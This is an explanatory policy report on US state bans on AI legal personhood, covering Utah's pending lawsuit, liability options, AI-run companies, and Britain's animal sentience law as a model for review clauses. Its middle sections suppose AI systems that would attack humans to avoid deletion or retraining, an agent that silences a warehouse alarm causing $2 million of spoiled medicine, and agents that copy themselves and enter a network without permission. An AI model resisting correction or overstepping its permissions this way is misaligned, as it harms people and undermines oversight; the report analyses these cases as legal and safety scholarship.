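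A challenge would therefore have to come from a human or company with something to lose, such as an heir in a dispute over a pet trust. For AI, the most likely challenger would be a company that wanted an AI system to hold property in the system's own name and could show that it had lost money because of the ban. Such a case may take years to appear, and until then the ban could remain in force without any court deciding whether it is valid.

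Utah has since created a three-judge panel to hear constitutional challenges, as McKellar (2026) describes in *A panel of judges made to hear Utah constitutional lawsuits is being challenged*. The Legislature has tried to move three prominent lawsuits to the panel, including one against the state's near-total abortion ban. The plaintiffs say that lawmakers exceeded their authority. Utah's Supreme Court heard arguments about the panel in October 2026.

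### Waiting for a decision

Both sides were due to finish filing their papers on the state's motion to dismiss by the end of April 2025. Davis wrote in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that the judge would then either hold a hearing or decide the motion on the papers. The State Bar of Michigan's *Animal Law Section Newsletter* (2025) listed the case as pending in November 2025, as did The Regulatory Review in June 2026. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

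If Judge Faust denies the motion, the case will continue and H.B. 249 will stay in force for now. If he grants it because the plaintiffs lack standing, Utah's courts will still not have decided whether the Legislature may forbid them to recognise a new kind of legal person.

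## Which policy options the AI bans close and which they leave open

Utah's ban stays in force alongside the other three unless Judge Faust strikes it down. Utah and Idaho forbid personhood for AI, while North Dakota and Tennessee only exclude AI from the definition of "person" in their statutes. How much these laws restrict a state depends on the policy it wants to adopt, so the table applies their wording to eight options.

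| Option | Utah | Idaho | North Dakota and Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court recognises an AI system as a legal person | Closed | Closed | Closed where a statute says "person"; less clear under common law |
| A city or agency gives AI legal status in a pilot | Closed | Probably closed | Not expressly banned, but state statutes would not treat the AI as a person |
| The legislature creates a limited, insured status | Open, by a new statute | Open, by a new statute | Open, by a new statute |
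| AI systems own property and make contracts for themselves | Closed until the legislature acts | Probably closed until the legislature acts | Closed where a statute gives the right to a "person" |
| AI runs a company | Open | Open | Open |
| Welfare rules put duties on humans | Open | Open | Open |
| The state accepts an AI entity created elsewhere | Open for a company, mostly closed for an AI system itself | Open for a company, uncertain for an AI system itself | Open for a company, uncertain for an AI system itself |
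| Developers and users are liable for harm | Open | Open | Open |

### Courts, cities and legislatures

AI Frontiers concludes that the main effect of all four laws is to stop judges from recognizing AI as a person, since AI systems had no rights to lose. The North Dakota and Tennessee laws leave judges a small gap because they rely on a definition, which controls how judges read statutes. A lawyer could argue that the definition doesn't apply to a common law claim, but few judges would be likely to accept this argument so soon after their legislature had decided that AI is not a person.

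The bans mainly limit what cities and agencies can learn. Suppose Salt Lake City wanted to test whether delivery robots would cause less damage if each had an account to pay for repairs. The city could run the trial with accounts owned by the robots' operators, but it could not test whether an AI system behaves differently when the money is its own. AI Frontiers recommends small trials of this kind before anyone settles the larger question.

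A legislature has more options. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making some robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. The EU has since dropped the idea, along with a planned directive on AI liability, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Scholars still propose narrower versions. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) summarises one by Novelli, who would use limited personhood to divide liability when many people and companies have shaped what a system does. Baeyaert would recognise AI only for particular purposes and keep humans ultimately liable. Any of these proposals would need a statute, even in a state without a ban.

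The bans still allow people to use AI to make contracts. Utah, like nearly every other state, has a law under which software can form a binding contract even if no human reviews it. But the party to the contract is the person or company using the software. An AI system cannot keep the payment or sue if the other side doesn't pay.

### Duties on humans, and entities from elsewhere

A state could require developers to preserve copies of retired AI models, or forbid them to train a system in ways that might make it suffer. These rules would put duties on humans, as animal cruelty laws do, and would not require AI to be a legal person. Utah already has both animal cruelty laws and a ban on animal personhood, so its courts would probably see no conflict between such rules and its ban on AI personhood.

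It is harder to tell whether the bans stop a state from recognising an AI entity created elsewhere. If the entity is a company, Utah can treat it like any other out-of-state company, even if an AI runs it. If another country declared an AI system itself to be a person, Utah's ban on "recognizing" personhood would apply. Idaho's law provides only that personhood shall not be "granted", so a lawyer there could argue that it doesn't cover accepting a status granted abroad.

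The US Constitution limits both states' bans by requiring states to honour each other's court judgments, with almost no exception for judgments they dislike. If another state let an AI system sue, and the system won damages from a Utah company, a Utah court might have to enforce the award despite the ban.

### Companies without people

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI system can already get many of the benefits of personhood through company law. As *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* explains, American rules for forming a limited liability company (LLC) don't explicitly require human agency. Bayern's method works roughly like this:

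1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, meaning its owner.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's private rulebook, under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The person withdraws, leaving a company with no members that can still own property, make contracts and sue.

The third step is the most doubtful. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, so the method works only if the operating agreement can waive that rule. A judge might also refuse to read a statute written for business owners as allowing a business with no owners. Keeping the person as owner avoids this problem, and the AI system can still make the decisions.

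None of the four bans clearly applies to Bayern's company. The legal person is the LLC, which is not on Utah's list and which Idaho's law protects. In North Dakota and Tennessee, an AI system probably can't be a member or manager if the LLC statute reserves those roles for a "person", but Bayern's method gives the AI neither role. It is a procedure the company has agreed to follow, like a pricing formula in a contract. A Utah judge might still treat a company consisting only of software as an AI, because it could do much of what legislators wanted to prevent.

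In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A public register would list its owners, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. A bank could then check almost instantly whether an AI agent had authority to spend $10,000.

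The A-corp proposal is meant to solve a problem that legal personhood alone would not. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet. The copies consult other companies' systems, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the systems no longer exist. Making the AI a legal person would not help, because nobody could tell whether there had been one AI or many. With A-corps, investigators would look for the certificate and hold the company behind it responsible.

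Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers of an A-corp to supervise its other systems, because a fine would take money and computing power that the managers need for their own goals. They think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, because someone like a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance beforehand to insist on dealing with a registered A-corp.

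A legislature would have to create A-corps by statute with or without a ban. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, currently requires corporate directors to be natural persons. This ordinary company law rule restricts AI-run corporations more than Utah's ban does.

### A $2 million loss in a Utah warehouse

Suppose a Utah company stores medicines in a refrigerated warehouse and lets an AI agent control the building. A software firm built the agent using another company's AI model. One weekend the agent turns off the cooling in one room to save electricity and silences the alarm so that nothing interrupts the saving. A customer's medicines, worth $2 million, spoil.

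The customer can sue the warehouse company today, though the storage contract may limit the damages. A warehouse must take reasonable care of the goods it stores, and giving an AI agent control over both the cooling and the alarm may not be reasonable. The customer can also sue the software firm, and perhaps the model's developer, for negligence or for selling a defective product. Those claims are harder to win, because the customer has to show what was wrong with the design and it is unsettled whether AI counts as a product.

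The customer cannot sue the agent. The customer also cannot simply rely on the rule that employers answer for their employees' mistakes, because the agent is not an employee. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a company whose founder uses a team of AI agents instead of human staff.

Utah also limits what each defendant must pay to its own share of the fault. If a jury puts 70% of the fault on the warehouse company and 30% on the software firm, but the warehouse company has only $500,000, the customer would collect $500,000 from the warehouse company and $600,000 from the software firm. The table compares this result with three ways of requiring $1 million of insurance.

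| Rule | What the customer collects |
|---|---|
| Today's law, with no insurance | $1.1 million |
| The AI agent has its own insured status and is the only one liable | $1.0 million |
| The AI agent's insurer pays first, and both companies are liable for the rest | $1.8 million |
| The warehouse company has to carry the insurance, and the AI agent has no status | $2.0 million |

The figures are invented, but they show that an insured AI status can leave a victim better or worse off. The last rule works best here because the insurance covers most of the warehouse company's $1.4 million share and the company can pay the remaining $400,000. Utah could adopt that rule without changing its ban.

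An AI agent's own insurer might pay without a long trial about who was at fault, but a legislature could require the same of a company's insurer, as Utah already does for some car accident injuries. Insurers would also have to estimate losses to decide what to charge, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that existing proposals for insuring AI agents mostly leave out how to do this.

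A separate legal status would be most useful when no owner can be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the examples of an owner who dies while the agent keeps running and one who hides behind anonymous companies. If the agent had that status and insurance, the victim could at least sue it. But an agent that nobody controls may be the least likely to keep up its insurance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes excluding such agents instead. An agent without a clear owner could not register, and one that lost its owner would lose its credentials, so registered systems would stop dealing with it.

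Personhood could also reduce what the customer recovers. If the agent were a person, a jury could presumably assign it part of the fault, and the two companies would owe less. The customer would lose money whenever the agent's insurance was too small to cover its share. Utah's ban prevents this shift of fault unless the Legislature allows it, and that may be the most practical protection the ban gives accident victims.

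### Contract rights as a safety measure

One prominent argument for giving AI systems rights is based on human safety more than on AI welfare. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that future AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, because these rights would make them less likely to attack people.

Salib and Goldstein consider systems that are roughly as capable as humans and whose goals partly conflict with ours. Today such a system would be property. A company that owned one would gain by deleting or retraining it to get a more obedient version. The system could foresee this, so it would gain by disabling humans first. Threatening to punish it would achieve little, because it would already expect to be deleted.

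They model the situation as a game in which higher numbers are better:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is therefore always better for the AI, and likewise for humans. Both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

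Salib and Goldstein think that giving the AI a right not to be deleted would be too fragile a solution. Under that right, humans could make the AI work for them but leave it 1,500 and keep 3,500, which both sides would prefer to fighting. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would need to keep at least 3,000 and the AI would need at least 1,000, which is more than the 3,999 available. Humans would also have to give something up to honor the right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it.

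A contract not to attack would fail too, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and a right to sue anyone who damaged it. Fines could then deter it, because it would have something to lose.

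This argument depends heavily on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value a gain now above the same gain later, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is still less than the gain from attacking. For trading to be worth more, the discount would have to be below 0.06% per trade. Systems that trade thousands of times a day might meet that condition, but a small chance of betrayal in each round would have much the same effect as a discount.

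Even in the improved game, peace depends on the two sides trusting each other, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a less hopeful result in a similar model, where peace is possible only if the AI expects to gain less from fighting than from cooperating. Contract rights would help only if they made the AI expect to gain more from cooperating.

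*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) lists three conditions for stable cooperation that AI development currently fails to meet. People can't reliably tell what an AI system wants, the system has no reason to think people are looking after its welfare, and it can do nothing when people break a deal. Contract rights would mainly address the last problem.

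The trades also need to stay worthwhile for the AI. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI system could be better than people at everything and still pay them to maintain its servers, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. They admit that this argument fails if the AI's scarcest resource is something people need to live, such as energy. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans, including a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less conflict between the two groups today. But humans can't copy themselves, and most can't expect to win a war with few losses, so this evidence may not apply to AI.

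*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI system permanent ownership of its computing resources and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Permanent ownership would be hard to combine with Salib and Goldstein's plan to punish lawbreaking systems by taking their resources.

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have rights that the bans stop courts from granting, but they don't expect judges to grant those rights anyway. They want legislatures to act before AI systems become dangerous, ideally as soon as the systems can use the rights to their own benefit. They think early rights would show that humans mean to cooperate. A ban suggests the opposite, although an AI system would presumably learn more from how people treated it than from a definition in Tennessee's code.

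Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that people could take the rights back if AI systems did something frightening. But AI systems have less reason to trust rights that a legislature can repeal by majority vote. Salib and Goldstein answer that profitable trade would give people a reason to keep their promises, but this again depends on the trade staying profitable.

### The case for exclusion

The fear that companies would use AI persons to escape blame is reasonable, because limiting liability is one of the main purposes of a company. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which opposes personhood for current AI systems, points out that an AI system has no money unless someone gives it some. A developer could give it very little. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, but they rarely do. Developers would probably take more risks if they were safe from lawsuits, and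 they are already innovating quickly without that protection.

AI systems might also accumulate wealth in a way people cannot, because they don't sleep or retire and could reinvest their earnings indefinitely. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could help a system become powerful enough to defeat humanity without losing much. They would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would punish violations harshly. Regulators would have to enforce these rules against systems that might be more capable than they are.

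If each copy of an AI system were a person with a vote, a company could control elections by making a million copies, more than the population of Wyoming. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, but they take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote.

Rights might also make it harder to turn off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, report that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have raised this concern. Alexander and Simon reply that the law already restricts people's liberty to protect others, for example through quarantine. Pausing an AI system while saving its weights and current state would be milder than deleting it. They add that the problem doesn't arise for AI systems with only company-style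 personhood, because a state can dissolve a company.

That reply is convincing in legal principle but less reassuring in an emergency, when officials might have only minutes to act. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem with recalls. A carmaker can recall a defective model, but a recall of AI systems with fundamental rights would have to respect those rights.

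Pope Leo XIV has made a moral argument for denying AI legal personhood. On October 30, 2026, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. The concern about responsibility remains even when there is enough money to compensate everyone. In the warehouse example, an insured AI agent might pay for all the medicines without anyone having to explain why the agent could silence the alarm.

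Salib and Goldstein say the best reason they can think of to worry about granting AI systems rights too early is that people might find it very hard to agree to take those rights away once the systems had become part of everyday life. A state that begins with a ban avoids that risk and can still grant rights later.

Together these arguments make a good case against giving AI systems broad rights now. They make a weaker case for the existing bans, because no court or legislature in the four states was about to grant such rights.

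### Whether narrower bans would do

Most of these aims can be achieved more directly. California bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously. In the warehouse case, such a rule would prevent either company from making that argument. Utah's ban helps only indirectly, by leaving no AI person to blame.

A state can keep AI systems from voting just by limiting the vote to human citizens. It doesn't need to ban AI personhood to do this, since companies have been legal persons for centuries without getting the vote.

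Wealth is harder to control. AI Frontiers suggests that a state could bar AI systems from having bank accounts or trading shares, but an AI system could still run a company that does both. The current bans have the same gap. Closing it would require changing company law, for instance by requiring every company to have a human manager and to disclose its owners. Ohio's stalled bill includes a version of the human-manager requirement, but none of the four enacted bans does.

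A state could address Leo's concern by requiring a named person to answer for each AI agent and to approve its most serious decisions. The bans require neither, so an AI system without personhood can still make a decision that nobody checks.

One advantage of broad bans over narrow laws is that they stop courts from granting kinds of rights that legislators did not foresee. A legislature that values this could keep the ban as it applies to courts and add a date for reviewing it.

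### What Congress could override

Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so Congress could override all four bans. It could, for example, let AI-run companies register with the federal government, and Utah's courts would then have to accept them as parties. Congress could also forbid AI personhood nationwide, which would stop states from creating even a limited status.

Recent federal proposals concern the burden that state AI laws place on the industry. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states with AI laws. The White House later urged Congress to override state laws that conflict with its approach. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that leading Democrats and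 Republicans had harshly criticised a bipartisan House draft, and that the administration had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order.

More recently, the AI company Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress that would override some state laws. After Politico published the bill in October 2026, Anthropic said the override wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

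The personhood bans are unlikely targets for any of these efforts because they put no duties on developers, which makes them hard to call burdensome. A federal law against state "regulation" of AI might cover them, depending on how Congress defined the word. If it did, AI systems would not become persons, but Utah's judges would go back to deciding the question themselves.

A broad federal law could affect the narrower alternatives more than it affects the bans on personhood. California's rule against blaming an autonomous AI system puts a burden on companies, as would compulsory insurance or a public register of AI agents. Congress could therefore block the state laws that deal most directly with AI accidents while leaving the bans in place.

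## Britain's animal sentience law: a statute designed to be revised

Four weeks after Idaho's governor signed the first ban on AI personhood, Britain passed a law about other beings whose capacity to feel is hard to prove. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 lists the animals that British law treats as sentient, meaning able to have feelings such as pain and pleasure, and lets ministers add to the list. It doesn't give those animals legal personhood or the right to sue, and it doesn't protect them directly, so boiling a live lobster doesn't violate the Act.

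The Act replaced an EU treaty duty that stopped applying to Britain when it left the European Union. The treaty requires member states to pay full regard to animal welfare in farming, fisheries, research and some other policy areas, "since animals are sentient beings". The Conservative Party promised new British laws on animal sentience in its 2019 manifesto.

### What the Act requires

The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* covers every vertebrate except humans. Among invertebrates, it covers cephalopod molluscs, such as octopuses and squid, and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimp. A minister can add other invertebrates by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve. Removing animals already covered, such as crabs, would require a new Act.

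Ministers must also maintain an Animal Sentience Committee and appoint its members. The committee chooses which government policies to examine and reports on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. A minister must answer each report in Parliament within three months, not counting long parliamentary breaks.

A minister can meet these duties without helping any animals. The environment department (Defra)'s *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) state that animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations. A minister may therefore consider the harm, explain why the policy is worth it, and go ahead.

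### How crabs and octopuses got onto the list

The bill originally left out invertebrates. In 2020 Defra had commissioned a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to review the evidence on sentience in cephalopods and decapods. The team published its findings on November 19, 2021. The House of Lords took up the bill again on December 6 and added both groups.

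Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 scientific studies. They judged each kind of animal by eight criteria:

1. It has nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damage.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change how it responds.
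5. It weighs a threat against the chance of a reward.
6. It protects itself in flexible ways when injured or threatened.
7. It learns by association, which is more than getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. When injured, it behaves as if it values painkillers.

No single criterion proves sentience. An animal could easily have nociceptors and feel nothing, for example. The team therefore rated its confidence that the animals met each criterion, from none to very high, based on the amount and reliability of the evidence. It counted high or very high confidence on seven criteria as very strong evidence of sentience, on five as strong evidence, and on three as substantial evidence.

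| Animals | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Nautiluses and penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below the lowest grade |

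The low scores mostly reflect a lack of research. The team was never highly confident that an animal failed a criterion. However, it had picked these groups because they seemed plausible candidates for sentience, and it thought jellyfish might well have failed.

Birch and his colleagues recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, including nautiluses. They pointed out that the law already protects all vertebrates based on intensive study of a few species, such as laboratory rats. Parliament took their advice, so the Act covers some animals that scientists have barely studied.

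This method would need major changes to work for AI. An AI system has no nociceptors, and a chatbot trained on human writing can describe pain or ask for relief whether or not it feels anything. But reviewers of AI systems could still publish their criteria and confidence levels in advance, which would let other researchers see which new findings should change the result.

### What the committee has changed

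By April 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee had published ten reports, on subjects ranging from glue traps to online safety, and ministers have answered at least eight. The committee says it aims to make ministers accountable to Parliament. The Act is working by that measure, but its effect on policy is harder to find.

In March 2026 the committee reported on new restrictions on lead ammunition, 20 days before the regulations came into force. It worried that three years might be too short for people who shoot livestock humanely to switch to other ammunition. It also suggested that officials consider licensing as a way to restrict lead in airgun pellets. In the *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026), ministers noted the committee's views and defended the three-year period. They promised to monitor the shooting industry's guidance but did not change the restrictions.

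The committee's February 2025 report on enforcement had more influence. It found that agencies coordinated poorly, enforced animal welfare laws inconsistently and missed too many offences. That December, ministers cited these findings in Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025) and promised to strengthen enforcement. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Animal welfare strategy for England 2025* (2026) welcomed the strategy but noted that it contained few clear measures of success.

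The same strategy promised guidance that boiling decapods alive is not an acceptable way to kill them. This would be the most tangible change for any of the animals added in 2021, but it depends on an older rule. Regulations from 2015 already forbid people to cause invertebrates avoidable pain when killing them. (The rule was obscure enough that the committee itself first wrote that the regulations left out crabs, and had to correct this in April 2026.)

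Campaigners combined that rule with the Birch review to argue that boiling lobsters is already illegal. A trained person can kill a lobster in ten seconds or less by splitting it, while boiling can take several minutes, so they say the suffering is avoidable. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes a letter making this case to the Welsh government. Campaigners had earlier put the argument to Defra and threatened legal action, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). The scientific review and the threat of a lawsuit probably mattered at least as much as the 2022 Act. At the end of March 2026, the minister Angela Eagle told Parliament that the guidance was still being developed (*Cephalopods and Shellfish*, 2026).

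Britain's main laws against cruelty still cover fewer animals than the sentience law. The general cruelty statute, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, covers neither octopuses nor crabs. The law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not crabs, so a researcher can perform a painful procedure on a crab without the licence needed for an octopus. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* (2026) calls such differences scientifically unjustifiable. Two committee members, Meredith and Hawkins (2026), wrote that opinion. The chair told MPs that it was not a formal report, so ministers had no duty to answer.

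Ministers can add invertebrates to the 2006 cruelty statute by regulation, without a new Act, once scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can feel pain or suffer. Birch and his colleagues advised in 2021 that the evidence was good enough. In March 2026 the government was still gathering evidence and had made no decision, according to Eagle (2026) in *Shellfish*. Some of that evidence concerns how the trade moves and handles live crabs, which is relevant to writing workable rules, but the Act's test is only whether the animals can suffer. The Home Office, which regulates animal experiments, had no timeline for adding crabs either, according to Jarvis (2025) in *Animal Experiments*.

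Ministers also haven't used their power to extend the 2022 list, although evidence about insects is growing. On November 26, 2026, a group of 126 academics and professionals published an open letter to ministers, which the philosopher Walter Veit (2026), a member of the group, reproduced in *Breaking News*. They complained that no standing process determines when new evidence should lead to a formal review. The committee doesn't fill this gap, because it examines policies and leaves the definition of sentience to others.

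### Adding a review to Utah's ban

In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, recommends the British law as a model for American states. The Act lists the animals that qualify and gives its committee no formal role in changing the list, so Rost is wrong to describe it as creating a committee to advise Parliament as the science evolves instead of legislating which species qualify. But his two proposals would partly fix the weakness that the 126 signatories complain about.

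The first is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. No state law on AI personhood has one, and Rost suggests a limit of ten years. If Utah's Legislature added such a clause to H.B. 249 in 2027, it might read:

> The words "artificial intelligence" lapse on July 1, 2037, unless the Legislature votes to keep them. Once they lapse, nothing else on this list applies to an AI system.

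The second sentence is necessary because Utah's list also includes "inanimate objects". Without it, a judge could decide that an AI system still counted as one. The bans on personhood for animals, rivers and weather would remain.

On July 1, 2037, courts, cities and agencies would get back the freedom they had before May 2024, but no AI system would become a person that day.

Rost's second proposal is a trigger. If a body such as the National Academies, a group of private scientific institutions that advises the US government, found that the understanding of AI's cognitive states had materially changed, the state would have to review its ban. In Utah's law, this might read:

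> If the National Academies make such a finding, a committee of the Legislature must hold public hearings on the ban within six months and publish its conclusions.

The trigger would be much weaker than the sunset clause, because the ban would stay in force during and after the review unless legislators repealed it. A later legislature could also cancel the hearings, or just not hold them, and a court would be reluctant to intervene. Utah could give the duty to the attorney general instead, as Britain gives ministers the duty to respond. It could also remove AI from the list automatically if the Legislature hasn't voted within two years of the finding. But then a private body's report could lead to the end of a state law without a vote, which opponents might challenge as an unlawful transfer of legislative power.

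Utah could also keep its ban and copy Britain more closely by appointing a committee to report on whether state policies consider the possible welfare of AI systems.

### Whether legislators would review anything

Legislatures can renew an expiring law without thinking much about it. Rost cites the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as a precedent for sunset clauses, but its history is mixed. Congress set an expiry date for 16 of the act's powers, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the remaining powers was due to expire in 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The new information came from Snowden, but the expiry date made it hard for legislators to avoid voting once they had it.

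Legislators might renew a ban on AI personhood in 2037 by a margin as lopsided as Oklahoma's 94–2 vote in 2026. If so, the sunset clause would have required little work from them, and the vote would at least show that they still supported the ban after seeing how AI had developed. If the ban were permanent, nobody could tell whether legislators still supported it or had forgotten it.

Britain's experience is another reason to prefer a fixed expiry date. The Lords acted on the Birch review within three weeks because a suitable bill was already before them. Ministers have still not acted on it under the 2006 Act, which sets them no deadline. A sunset clause guarantees a bill that new evidence can influence. A state could get more from the clause by commissioning a scientific review due a year before the ban expires.

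The trigger has a different problem, because it gives influence to whoever decides what the chosen body studies. Sponsors, often federal agencies, pay for most National Academies studies, so a state's review might depend on whether a federal agency wanted one. AI companies would also have a reason to lobby the panel. Rost acknowledges that companies could use claims about AI's moral status to resist regulation, and that some critics see the talk of uncertainty as a corporate strategy. People could also dispute what "materially changed" means, because knowledge of how AI systems work changes every year, but scientists may never agree on whether a machine can feel.

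Rost's trigger limits this danger because the scientists could only start a review, and elected legislators would still decide what to do. A state could also name several bodies and require them to publish their criteria before they begin, as Birch's team could have done for any later review of insects. Even so, a fixed review date is harder to manipulate than a scientific finding.

Supporters of a ban may reasonably object that they want a lasting answer, since companies that build AI systems, insurers and accident victims all benefit from knowing who can be liable. A state could address this concern by putting an expiry date only on the denial of personhood and not on its liability rules.

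A ban with a sunset clause can expire even though most legislators want to keep it. This happened with the federal ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew it as part of another bill, but that bill failed and the ban expired in September. Supporters of a ban on AI personhood might fear the same result, especially if AI companies had become powerful enough by then to block a vote. A state could reduce this risk by extending the ban automatically for one year if the Legislature missed the deadline, which would give supporters a second chance to hold a vote.

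## How hard these laws are to repeal, and whether grants outlast denials

None of the four AI bans has a sunset clause, so each stays in force until legislators repeal it or a court strikes it down. Repeal takes only an ordinary majority, but legislators may never try. The bans are too recent to have a track record, so the evidence has to come from older laws.

### How long laws last

The best figures come from American referendums. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff summarises a 2023 study of more than 800 state policies that voters approved or rejected after 1900. Every vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Policies that barely passed were probably about as popular as those that barely failed, so any later difference between the two groups should come mostly from whether they passed.

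A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed proposals passed in the first few years or decades, as campaigners tried again. After that, the gap hardly closed.

Freitas-Groff thinks the policies last mainly because people stop paying attention. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and afterwards most people move on. Policies with large effects or costs lasted about as long as the others, so triviality alone does not explain why they lasted. He also found no evidence that policies build their own support over time. Smaller samples of ordinary legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

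These results suggest that a ban on AI personhood could easily last for decades. But the votes on these bans probably matter less than the average vote in the study, partly because they weren't close. Tennessee's House passed its ban almost unanimously, so if the bill had failed in 2026, legislators would probably have passed something similar soon afterwards. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, winning a vote had about 25% less effect after a century for policies with more than 55% support, because many of them would have passed eventually anyway.

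The second reason is publicity. A vote's outcome had less lasting effect when the policy directly affected many people or had already received a lot of news coverage. AI will probably get more attention in the coming decades, although people could still stop discussing personhood while they argue about jobs or accidents.

The conditions under which Congress passes a law may also affect how long it stays unchanged. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) point to divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and the Senate at enactment to explain why Congress soon strengthens or weakens some major laws while others keep their original form. If such divisions also make state laws less stable, the AI bans should be fairly stable, because Republicans held the governor's office and both chambers in all four states when the bans passed.

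Party conflict can also keep an old law in place. Merrill (2018) argues in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* that Congress now finds it very hard to amend many of its most important statutes, such as the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, and that polarisation is making this worse. The obstacle is different in Idaho and Utah, where the party that can change the law without the other's help is the one that passed the bans.

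### The Dickey Amendment and the 96 percent figure

A law may also discourage people from doing things it allows. The best-known example is the Dickey Amendment, a 1996 restriction that The Regulatory Review compares with the AI bans. It stops the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from spending injury-prevention money on promoting gun control. The amendment's wording, quoted in the Joint Economic Committee's *Gun Violence*, does not mention research.

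But besides adding this sentence, Congress cut $2.6 million from the budget of the CDC's injury centre, the amount the centre had spent on firearm research the year before. Mark Rosenberg, the centre's director at the time, later said that the wording "scared people", according to *Access Denied*, by Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a group that campaigned for gun control. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that officials and researchers were unsure what they could study. After 2001 the centre stopped using the word "firearm" in its basic call for research proposals.

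The figure of 96 percent comes from the CDC's own spending data, which Mayors Against Illegal Guns averaged over four-year periods and adjusted for inflation:

| Period | Average yearly CDC spending on preventing firearm injuries, in 2012 dollars |
|---|---|
| 1993–1996 | $2.54 million |
| 1997–2000 | $1.15 million |
| 2001–2004 | $0.97 million |
| 2005–2008 | $0.56 million |
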